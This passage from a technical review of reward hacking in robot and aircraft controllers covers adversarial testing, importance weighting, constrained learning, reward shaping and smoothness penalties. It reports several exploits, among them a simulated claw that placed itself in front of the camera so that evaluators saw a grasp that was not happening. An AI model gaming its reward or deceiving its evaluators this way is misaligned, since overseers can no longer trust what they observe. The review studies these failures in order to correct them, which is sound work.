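ACAS X's internal state was hidden, so the program controlled the encounter by choosing the simulator's random seeds. Replaying the same seeds reproduced each failure exactly. The same technique could search for the random draws that make a stochastic policy or sampling planner start a dive, although Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues did not test such a controller.

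The search produced near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In the two-aircraft case, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The search was designed to cause near-collisions, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In nearly six million encounters simulated without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000.

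Many of the failures required unlikely behaviour, such as a pilot initially doing the opposite of what the system advised. Others revealed a real weakness: in some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same climb rate, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues also ran two systems side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in only one. Searching 2,700 encounters in each direction, they found 28 near-collisions specific to ACAS X and 39 specific to the system it was replacing. They suggest using such comparisons to check whether a new version has introduced problems. The method would also suit comparing a controller before and after a correction.

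### A test agent that exploited its own reward

The reward used to train a test agent may also contain loopholes. Huck and colleagues' simulated factory worker repeatedly triggered a mobile robot's emergency stop instead of causing a collision, which sometimes stalled the simulation completely. The researchers added a rule that ended an attempt if the worker stayed in the laser scanner's range for too long, but this only reduced the problem. Rewarding only the highest risk in each attempt removed it and also cut average running times by 19–61%.

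The worker caused more collisions than random sampling in 19 of 27 comparisons with the original reward, and in 24 with the corrected one. Huck and colleagues also sorted the collisions into up to nine types, using criteria such as direction and speed. Across nine test set-ups, the worker trained with the corrected reward found 62 of 78 possible combinations of type and set-up, only slightly more than the 59 found by random sampling. A long list of failures from a learned tester may therefore contain many repeats of the same few problems.

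### Turning failures back into a rate

Directed search makes failures more common than they would be in normal use. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by giving less weight to situations that the search has over-represented:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of situation $x_i$ in normal use, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

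Suppose that 1% of an aircraft's flights start high up, that 10% of these end in a dive, and that no others do. The true rate of dives is 0.1%. Engineers fly 1,000 tests and start half of them high up, which produces about 50 dives. Each dive has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. Random testing would need about 50,000 flights to record as many dives.

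The method becomes unreliable if the search undersamples some failures. In this example, a flight that starts low has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so a single unexpected dive from there would triple the estimate to about 0.3%. If such dives are possible but none occurs in the test, the estimate will be too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) illustrates this with a mathematical test problem that has three separate failure regions, where adaptive methods can easily miss the third and give a biased estimate.

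Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 directed episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. That is a 34-fold reduction, compared with 3,100-fold for finding a single fall. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones and using the random estimate if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes.

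The same weighting works for a policy's own noise. In the earlier example, a dive began when an elevator command was at least 3.5 standard deviations below the average, which happened about once in 4,300 draws. Shifting the noise down by 3.5 standard deviations would make half the draws low enough to start a dive, and each of those draws would have a weight of at most 0.0022. But when a search changes the noise at every step, the weights multiply. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the whole run has a weight of almost 14,000.

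*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs from language models, whose outputs are also sampled at random. The method adjusts a copy of the model to produce a rare output more often, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original and monitoring how uneven the importance weights become. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. It was not tested on robots.

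He and colleagues applied importance weighting to robots. Their simulated four-legged robot initially failed at a rate of about 3.6 in 10,000, so random testing would find one failure in about 2,800 runs. They also weighted 50 trials of a real arm picking up a banana. The weights were so uneven that the trials gave only as much precision as about 12 equally weighted ones, so the estimated failure rate of 3.7% for their improved controller is very imprecise.

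### What a clean test supports

A random test that measures a behaviour and finds no instance of it puts an upper limit on its rate under the conditions sampled. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Similarly, 3,000 runs without a fall put no limit on how often a robot slides on its hips if nobody measured which parts touched the floor.

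A directed search that finds nothing does not provide such a limit by itself. When Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues' program found no near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A changed controller also needs its own test, because even one further training update can alter how often a policy fails.

Simulated tests also can't fully establish how the real machine will behave. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for real performance. This can extract more information from the real trials when the simulator predicts their results well. But if a behaviour depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as a flexible wing or a worn joint, it may never appear in simulation, and only the real trials can put an upper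 bound on its rate. Even if the behaviour didn't appear in fifty real trials, its rate could still be as high as about 6%.

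## Correcting the reward

Engineers can add a penalty to the reward based on a measure of the unwanted behaviour, such as the most height an aircraft loses in any five seconds. They then need a different measure to check the result, because a controller penalised for losing more than 100 feet in that time can learn to lose 99 feet.

### Penalties that set their own weight

Someone has to choose how large a penalty to put on a behaviour. In the invented dive and orbit example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 0.29 per step of the dive makes the two returns equal, but on a real aircraft nobody knows this figure in advance.

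*Constrained* reinforcement learning lets engineers set a limit instead. They define a cost separately from the reward and look for the policy with the highest return $J_R$ whose expected discounted cost $J_C$ stays within a limit $d$. A common method, Lagrangian relaxation, trains the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

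Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it.

Suppose each step of the dive has a cost of 1, the orbit has no cost, the limit is 5 and $\eta$ is 0.001. The dive has a discounted cost of about 98, so the weight rises by about 0.093 per round of training. After four rounds the weight reaches 0.37, and a policy that is fully optimised in each round switches to the orbit. The cost is now zero, so the weight falls by 0.005 per round, and about 17 rounds later the policy returns to the dive.

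This oscillation meets the limit on average. A stochastic policy that dives in 5% of flights could also meet it, and would be the best policy under this constraint because dives earn more reward. A limit on an average can therefore turn a constant problem into a rare one, which is harder to find. A limit of zero rules out deliberate dives, but then the weight can never fall. Every accidental dip raises it, and the policy may become too cautious to manoeuvre.

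Constraints also leave the reward unchanged. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture the real objective.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Engineers also add rewards to guide a policy towards behaviour it would otherwise seldom find. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can create new exploits. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise retreat, so the controller rode in small circles, much like the agent in Knox's grid example. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions a football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the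 ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. Moving to a better state earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much.

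Imagine a loop of four positions that are 10, 9, 8 and 9 metres from the goal. Let the potential be 10 minus the distance, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99:

| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m to 9 m | 1 | 0.99 |
| 9 m to 8 m | 1 | 0.98 |
| 8 m to 9 m | 0 | −1.01 |
| 9 m to 10 m | 0 | −1.00 |
| Whole lap, discounted | 1.99 | 0 |

With the progress reward, circling for ever has a discounted return of about 50. Riding straight to the goal earns about 10 for progress, and a reward of 20 for arriving would raise that only to about 28, so circling was the better policy for the bicycle. With the potential-based reward, circling earns nothing, and the reward for arriving makes riding to the goal the better policy.

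### Why the best policy stays the same

Over a whole episode, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential counts as zero once the episode is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the episode began, not on the policy's actions, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore rank all policies identically, which meets the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues proved for unhackable rewards. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, shows that shaping also lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, which leaves each action's advantage unchanged.

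The last step of an episode must subtract the accumulated potential, a condition that is easy to miss. Suppose the potential rises as an aircraft gets closer to its target, and the episode ends when the aircraft crashes beside the target. Without the subtraction, the aircraft keeps the bonus it received for getting close.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in every environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that separately.

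The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. If a dive has a return of 88 and an orbit 60, and the starting state has a potential of 30, the shaped returns are 58 and 30. The dive still leads by 28, as it would with any potential, including one based on altitude. The altitude penalty at Texas A&M could change which behaviour scored best only because it was not potential-based.

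Potential-based shaping can change how soon a policy finds the behaviour that the reward already favours. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for methods that keep a table of action values, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting values in the table. The potential is an initial guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial values are too low may take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time, while in a deterministic environment optimistic values keep that time manageable.

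The practical gains on robots may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid and found that the potential-based version learned only marginally faster. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights, which would save some tuning. The standard proofs assume that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews systems that update their guidance during training and finds little theory on how a changing signal interacts with neural networks, critics and replay buffers.

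Many designers add shaping that does not take this form. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on learned driving and found that 13 included rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and to keep any shaping separate from the true reward. They warn that shaping can speed up learning but lower the best performance the policy can reach.

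### Treating the reward as evidence

Instead of patching the formula, a robot can treat it as a clue to what the designer wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name *inverse reward design*. They assumed that a designer picks a formula because it produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind, and that it may mean little elsewhere. In symbols,

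$$P(R^* \mid \tilde{R}, M) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*, M)\,P(R^*)$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the formula the designer wrote, $M$ is the training environment and $R^*$ is a candidate for the true reward. A candidate becomes more probable if a designer who held it would have been likely to write $\tilde{R}$ for that environment.

The Texas A&M laboratory's early controllers flew at a fixed altitude, so the image reward worked equally well whether or not its designers cared about height. Suppose inverse reward design left two candidate rewards, one that does not depend on height and one that subtracts 1 for every step of a dive. The dive would earn 88 under the first and about −10 under the second, while the orbit would earn 60 under both. A planner that maximizes the lowest reward across the plausible candidates would choose the orbit, even though nobody had specified a preference about altitude.

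This works only if the candidate rewards can include altitude. A quantity that the designers never thought of would be missing from the candidates too. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to predict what behaviour many different reward formulas would have produced in training. A robot that avoids everything its designers left unspecified will also avoid some useful behaviour.

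### Learning from comparisons, and the claw that only seemed to grasp

People who cannot write down a reward can often recognise the behaviour they want. In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A network, the *reward model*, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices, usually through

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}_A - \hat{R}_B)}}$$

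where $\hat{R}_A$ and $\hat{R}_B$ are the summed rewards that the model gives to the clips. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of preferring A. The policy then trains on the model's rewards while people compare more clips.

Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated claw to grasp objects. The evaluators watched through a single camera, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

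Depth, like altitude in the camera task, did not affect the score. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake, because the evaluators were already reporting accurately what they saw. The cues worked by giving them the missing information, as a second camera or a touch sensor in the claw might have done. But any earlier comparisons that favoured the trick would still be in the reward model's training data, and a team may have to discard or relabel them.

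### Adjusting the reward by trial and error

Engineers usually correct the reward informally. They train a policy, watch it, change a weight and train again. Knox and colleagues call this *trial-and-error reward design* and list it as a warning sign. In the subtitle of their 2023 paper on the practice, Booth and colleagues name two dangers, overfitting and invalid task specifications.

Overfitting here means that the reward works only in the setting where it was tuned. Suppose an engineer raises the penalty on the dive until the policy stops diving, at 0.29 per step. From the original height, the dive now earns 59.9 and the orbit 60. If the aircraft starts high enough to dive for 500 steps, the dive earns 60.6, so it returns. A reward can also overfit to a learning algorithm. If the algorithm is too weak to find an exploit, the reward looks sound until someone replaces the algorithm with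 a better one.

Knox and colleagues recommend using observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes or to tune a separate shaping reward. The true reward then stays fixed while the designers experiment, and they can compare policies trained on different versions.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now run the trial-and-error loop themselves. A model reads a description of the task, writes several reward functions as short programs, receives a report on the policies trained with them, and revises the best reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which one such method, Eureka, wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

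Some methods test a reward before using it for training. One of them, CARD, keeps recordings from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. This automates a check similar to the comparison of returns that Knox and colleagues recommend, and it would catch a reward that still scores a recorded dive above a successful flight.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods under the same conditions. Two of its authors then watched the resulting policies and rated whether each robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In an assistive task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one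 point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The benchmark's reward was at fault in the humanoid tasks. To check this, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot, and both earned about as much as the learned policies. A language model that searches for whatever scores best on such a benchmark will select for the same faults. The study had only two raters, but a few examples are enough to show that a reward has a loophole.

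### Learned judges of success

Several recent systems also use a model to judge behaviour. An automated reward designer for the racing game Gran Turismo (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to choose the better of two policies, then collects human feedback on the winner. RDA (2026) gives such a model frames sampled at regular intervals from a video and uses it to rate how fully the robot completed its task. Neither system needs a hand-written test of success.

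These judges do well when success is visible. On simulated tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, human ratings of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score. The correlation was 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. People watching a video cannot see how hard a robot is pressing and find it difficult to judge the speed of an odd gait. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that a vision-language model will have the same trouble, and RDA's results were less consistent on these two sets of tasks. In some clips, the camera angle hid the outcome, but the model scored them anyway until a person noticed and rendered the videos again. The claw's behaviour nine years earlier had relied on the same gap between what the camera showed and what had happened.

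An improved version of RDA gave the judge the robot's state as well as the pictures, and made four other changes. It scored higher on the benchmark than the original and all but one of the published methods that use the benchmark's score directly. A higher score does not show that the robots moved more naturally.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another group of methods accepts that the reward is flawed and limits how far training can exploit it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on an approach that Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025. It starts from a *reference policy* that people already trust. In the situations this policy visits, the written reward is assumed to have a correlation $r$ with the true one. Elsewhere the two may differ without limit, so training pays a penalty for going elsewhere:

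$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $J$ is an average reward per step, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the written reward under the reference policy, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in each situation. The quantity $\chi^2$ is the sum of $\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over all situations, minus 1.

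Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time at low altitude, and consider only the division between low and normal altitude:

| New policy's time at low altitude | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 4.9 |

The penalty is small for a slight change from the reference policy and large for a policy that habitually dives. If the reference never flies low, any time the learned policy spends at low altitude carries an infinite penalty. The same applies to good behaviour that the reference lacks. A team whose only safe policy flies straight and level could not use this method to obtain an orbit. An autopilot that already orbits would be a suitable reference, but the learned policy could then only refine what the autopilot does.

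Liu and colleagues go further and prepare for the worst. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the written one, and maximise the return under whichever of these is least favourable to the policy. With the written reward rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, they prove that the true reward improves by at least

$$r\,J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}})^2}$$

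measured in standard deviations of the true reward. For example, take $r = 0.8$ and two policies that both raise the written reward by 2. If the first has a $\chi^2$ of 5, its true reward is certain to rise by at least 1. If the second has a $\chi^2$ of 24.25, the bound is −1.1, so the same gain on paper might hide a loss.

In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' version, and a higher and steadier average across a wide range of correlations. The average is the more informative result, because the method optimises the worst case. Both methods depend on $r$, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward, so an engineer has to guess it. An optimistic guess makes the bound meaningless.

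### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Singha's method trains several critics from different starting weights and collects several people's ratings of each action. It gives the reward less weight where the critics disagree or the ratings vary, and it needs no reference policy. In tests with simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods in small grid worlds, and consistent benefits on two simulated walking robots.

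The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where it is uncertain. This assumption suits a reward model trained on few examples of some behaviour. The method would have helped little with the claw, because evaluators who look through the same camera will agree. It would not obviously help with the dive either, because the image formula gives an exact score without annotators, and after thousands of dives the critics would presumably give similar estimates of the reward for a dive.

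### Screening experience for exploits

Opryshko and colleagues' modification-considering value learning discards an experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that the agent currently rates lower. If the agent's estimate of any policy's true return is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, this screening is guaranteed not to accept an experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, or to reject one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. With an error of up to 5, for example, it can still accept an experience that lowers the return by less than 10, or reject one that raises it by less than 10.

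They tested it on three standard simulated robots, each with an exploit that they had planted:

| Robot | Planted exploit |
|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | A hidden button that pays 50 once the arm has stayed in a small region for 15 frames |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | A bonus for high contact force at forward speed, imitating a saturated motion sensor |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | A bonus for running fast with the front tip low, imitating a failed optical sensor |

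TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, exploited the bonuses. With screening, it performed about as well on the intended task as an algorithm trained on the true reward. A policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse, so screening did not work simply by keeping the policy from changing. Each result is an average over ten runs.

To save computing time, the method screens an experience only when its reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction. The planted bonuses were easy to detect this way because the agents had first learned from random movements, which seldom trigger such bonuses. A diving aircraft, however, earns the usual reward for an object near the centre of the picture, which an agent could learn to predict from random flights. The screening would then probably not flag the dive, and an agent that did examine it would have no reason to rate it badly.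 The experiments therefore support the method more for sudden faults in a reward signal, such as a broken sensor, than for a formula that was incomplete from the beginning.

### Costs that allow for a planner's limits

A planner can perform badly even with a correct cost function, because it plans only a short way ahead, searches imperfectly and relies on an approximate model. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore gave a planner a different cost function and used the true one to score its driving. They tested 85 sets of weights on a simulated car and kept the set that produced the lowest true cost.

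In one scenario, the car was behind a slower vehicle and should have changed lanes. The planner looked 5 steps ahead in a 15-step drive. Over 5 steps, the penalty for crossing the lane line outweighed the benefit of extra speed, so the car slowed down and stayed in its lane. The best substitute objective penalised driving in the centre of the lane. This would be an odd goal in itself, but it pushed the car into the next lane and cut the true cost by 86%.

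Other substitute costs compensated for different weaknesses in the planner. One helped it out of a local optimum when another car blocked its exit. When a slow driver ahead might move into either lane, the planner using the true cost picked a lane and braked, because its plans did not allow for learning more later. With a substitute cost, it waited until the other driver had chosen. Jain and colleagues also had some success against a steady disturbance, such as a crosswind, that was missing from the planner's model. Adding an estimate of the cost beyond the horizon, as Howell and colleagues suggest, helped compensate for the planner's short horizon, and combining that estimate with a substitute cost worked even better.

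The same approach might correct a planner that dives because it looks only 80 steps ahead, by penalising the first moments of a descent more than the true cost does. The true cost must already be right, because the search uses it to choose among substitutes. In the four case studies, Jain and colleagues also tuned and tested each substitute from a single starting situation. Each substitute also fits only one particular planner. If a faster computer later allows a longer horizon, the planner may no longer need a penalty for keeping to the centre of the lane, and leaving that penalty in place may make it weave.

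## Correcting the actions, the simulator and the starting point

Engineers can also correct these behaviours while leaving the task reward as it is, or adding only a preference for smoother movement. They can limit what the policy may command, change the simulator, start training from a better policy, or check each command in flight.

### Limiting what the policy can command

The Texas A&M aircraft stopped diving once its policy commanded only a bank angle, twice a second, and a conventional controller handled the rest of the flying. A restriction like this shrinks the set of policies that training can reach. If none of the remaining policies can dive, an error in the reward cannot make the aircraft dive. The restriction can also lower the best achievable performance, because it may exclude the best way of doing the intended task.

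An inner controller takes over the fast adjustments that keep the machine stable. In *TACO*, Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to output the total thrust and three rotation rates of an acrobatic quadrotor 100 times a second. A conventional controller running 1,000 times a second converts these into motor commands, so the policy cannot set individual motors directly.

Even with an inner controller, the policy can still choose a bad path. In *Effectiveness of Warm-Start PPO for Guidance with Highly Constrained Nonlinear Fixed-Wing Dynamics*, Coletti, Williams and colleagues put an inner controller under a policy that had to steer a simulated flying wing to a target point. The controller never commanded more than 45 degrees of bank, but under policies trained with PPO alone, the aircraft often spiralled away and reached the target only 2% of the time.

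Splitting the job between two controllers can also reduce performance. *Model-Free versus Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Fixed-Wing UAV Attitude Control* (Olivares, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) cites drone-racing research which concluded that separate planning and attitude controllers lead to worse solutions than a single policy trained on the whole task. Removing commands limits the manoeuvres a policy can fly. For example, a policy that controls only the bank angle cannot fly a loop.

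Sending commands less often prevents fast oscillation, because a policy that acts twice a second cannot produce an oscillation above 1 Hz. However, it also makes the machine slower to react. Yin and colleagues' quadrotor did 14 flips in 6.6 seconds, so at two commands a second it would have received less than one command per flip.

### Motors that oscillated in real flight

Some unintended behaviour is barely visible in the flight path. Neuroflight, developed at Boston University, trains a network in simulation to fly a racing quadrotor. The pilot requests a rotation rate about each axis, and the network sets the four motors to match it. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of dozens of these networks could control the real drone.

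That network followed the pilot's commands about as well as a conventional controller, but the motors drew almost three times as much current and overheated. The network's commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 Hz. If it ran at the same rate as its successor, about 730 commands a second, its commands reversed direction at almost every step.

A tracking reward encourages extreme commands because it counts only the remaining error. Suppose the error starts at 10, and the penalty at each step equals the error that remains. Closing the gap by 2 per step gives a total penalty of 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20, while closing it by 5 per step gives a total of 5. The policy therefore earns more reward by using full power when the error is large. Near the target, full power causes an overshoot, and the policy may then apply full power in the opposite direction.

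The drone's inertia keeps this rapid oscillation from changing its rotation rate much. If alternating commands accelerate the rotation by up to 10,000 degrees per second squared in each direction, the rotation rate swings by about 480 degrees per second either way when the commands alternate at 3.3 Hz, but by only about 5 at 330 Hz. The faster oscillation therefore barely changes a reward based on tracking error, even though the motors work much harder.

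Training can produce policies that give extreme commands even when those commands are not optimal. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, El Mabsout and Mancuso (2021) built a simple test problem in which one action of the right size removes the whole error. The learned policies still switched between near-maximum commands. The researchers suspect that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local optimum.

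Neuroflight's designers had anticipated the problem and used a reward that penalised abrupt changes in motor commands. They had also matched the simulated drone's shape, weight and thrust to the real one. The network flew smoothly in simulation, but the real drone's motors oscillated.

Sensor noise is one likely reason. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of changing commands:

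$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \left\|J\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \|J\|\left\|\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right\|$$

Here $a$ is the command, $s$ is the true state, $\varepsilon$ is the sensor error, and $J$ measures how sharply the policy's output responds to its inputs. The last term is zero in a simulator without noise. A policy that reacts sharply to tiny differences in its inputs can therefore produce smooth commands in simulation but rough ones in flight.

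### Penalising abrupt commands

The 2021 paper introduced a method called CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It subtracts two penalties from the objective $J_\pi$ that training maximises:

$$J_\pi^{\text{CAPS}} = J_\pi - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar{s}_t)\|$$

The temporal penalty, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares the policy's actions in consecutive states. The spatial penalty, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares its action in a state with its action in $\bar{s}_t$, a copy of that state altered slightly to imitate sensor noise. Training can update the policy network directly from the gradients of these penalties, whereas a penalty in the reward affects the policy through the critic's estimates.

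The Boston University group measured these results in real flights:

| Controller | Average tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS, with both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 |
| *How to Train your Quadrotor* | 4.20 | 5.86 |

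CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight, which the researchers describe as an almost 80% reduction in power consumption. Tracking error rose by 79% but stayed within what they considered acceptable. Every CAPS policy they trained could fly the drone.

A simulated comparison isolates the effect of the penalties. With a reward for tracking alone, adding them reduced a measure of high-frequency motor activity from 0.376 to 0.002. The flight tests do not isolate this effect, because the CAPS policies also had a simpler reward than Neuroflight.

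*How to Train your Quadrotor*, a companion paper, keeps smoothness in the reward but changes how the terms combine. It scores tracking, smoothness and thrust from 0 to 1, adds 0.001 to each score, caps the result at 1, and takes the geometric mean of the three. If tracking and thrust score 1 but smoothness scores 0, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0.1, so good tracking cannot make up for very rough commands. The network also receives its previous motor commands as input, and it trains on continuously varying pilot commands instead of sudden steps.

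The strongest oscillation fell from about 330 to 130 Hz and became much weaker, while tracking improved. The framework changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Some policies still jolted in roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw. Preliminary tests also suggested that longer training made the real motors noisier, although it improved performance in simulation.

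Adding an ordinary smoothing filter to a trained network's output is riskier, because the filter changes how the machine responds to the network's commands and the network has not been trained to compensate. In the simple test problem from the 2021 paper, one common type of filter caused a complete loss of control.

### Newer smoothing methods

The effect of a smoothness penalty in the reward can depend on the learning algorithm. Olivares and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated fixed-wing drone and measured how much the control surfaces moved between steps. With Soft Actor-Critic, a reward penalty cut this movement from 10.07 to 0.50. With PPO, the movement rose from 1.98 to 13.78, even after they retuned the penalty. The temporal part of CAPS reduced it to 0.53 with Soft Actor-Critic and 1.47 with PPO.

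Another test used a sampling planner that takes some of its candidate plans from a learned policy. CAPS smoothed the policy's suggestions but did not reliably smooth the planner's final actions. Penalising abrupt actions in the planner's reward worked better, cutting the movement from 4.37 to 0.54.

Yin and colleagues limit the network's sensitivity directly. After every update, they check how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs and scale down any layer that exceeds a set limit. If each of three layers can magnify a difference by at most 1.5, the whole network can magnify it by at most about 3.4, before any rescaling of its inputs and outputs. Policies trained this way no longer commanded extreme rotation rates in a simulated turning test, and one of them produced a steadier throttle on the real quadrotor.

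Ahn and colleagues argue that a temporal penalty may be enough. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty, which is also a squared difference.

CATS raises the smoothness penalty steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, it lowered a measure of high-frequency commands by an average of 63.2% without reducing the return overall. For a four-legged robot trained with Soft Actor-Critic, the gradual increase led to a higher return than applying the full penalty from the start. The return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with CATS.

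Smoothness penalties can also suppress movements that a robot needs. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a full-size humanoid to copy recorded human movements. Removing the effort and smoothness penalties from the reward raised its success rate on one set of unfamiliar movements from 98.2% to 99.5%, but a measure of how abruptly its commands changed rose from 0.54 to 1.46. They then used Grad-CAPS, which penalises sudden changes in the rate at which commands vary and so allows fast but steady movements. The measure fell to 0.56, and the success rate was 99.0%.

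A smoothness penalty should discourage exploits that depend on twitching or vibration, such as those of Sims's simulated swimmers. It would do little to prevent a dive or a slow circle, because both can be smooth.

### Repairing or varying the simulator

Repairing the simulator can remove an exploit completely, but someone has to find the fault first. To stop agents surfing on boxes, developers need to change the rule for how agents move. To stop them vibrating across the floor, developers need to add damping or shorten the time steps. The policy then needs more training.

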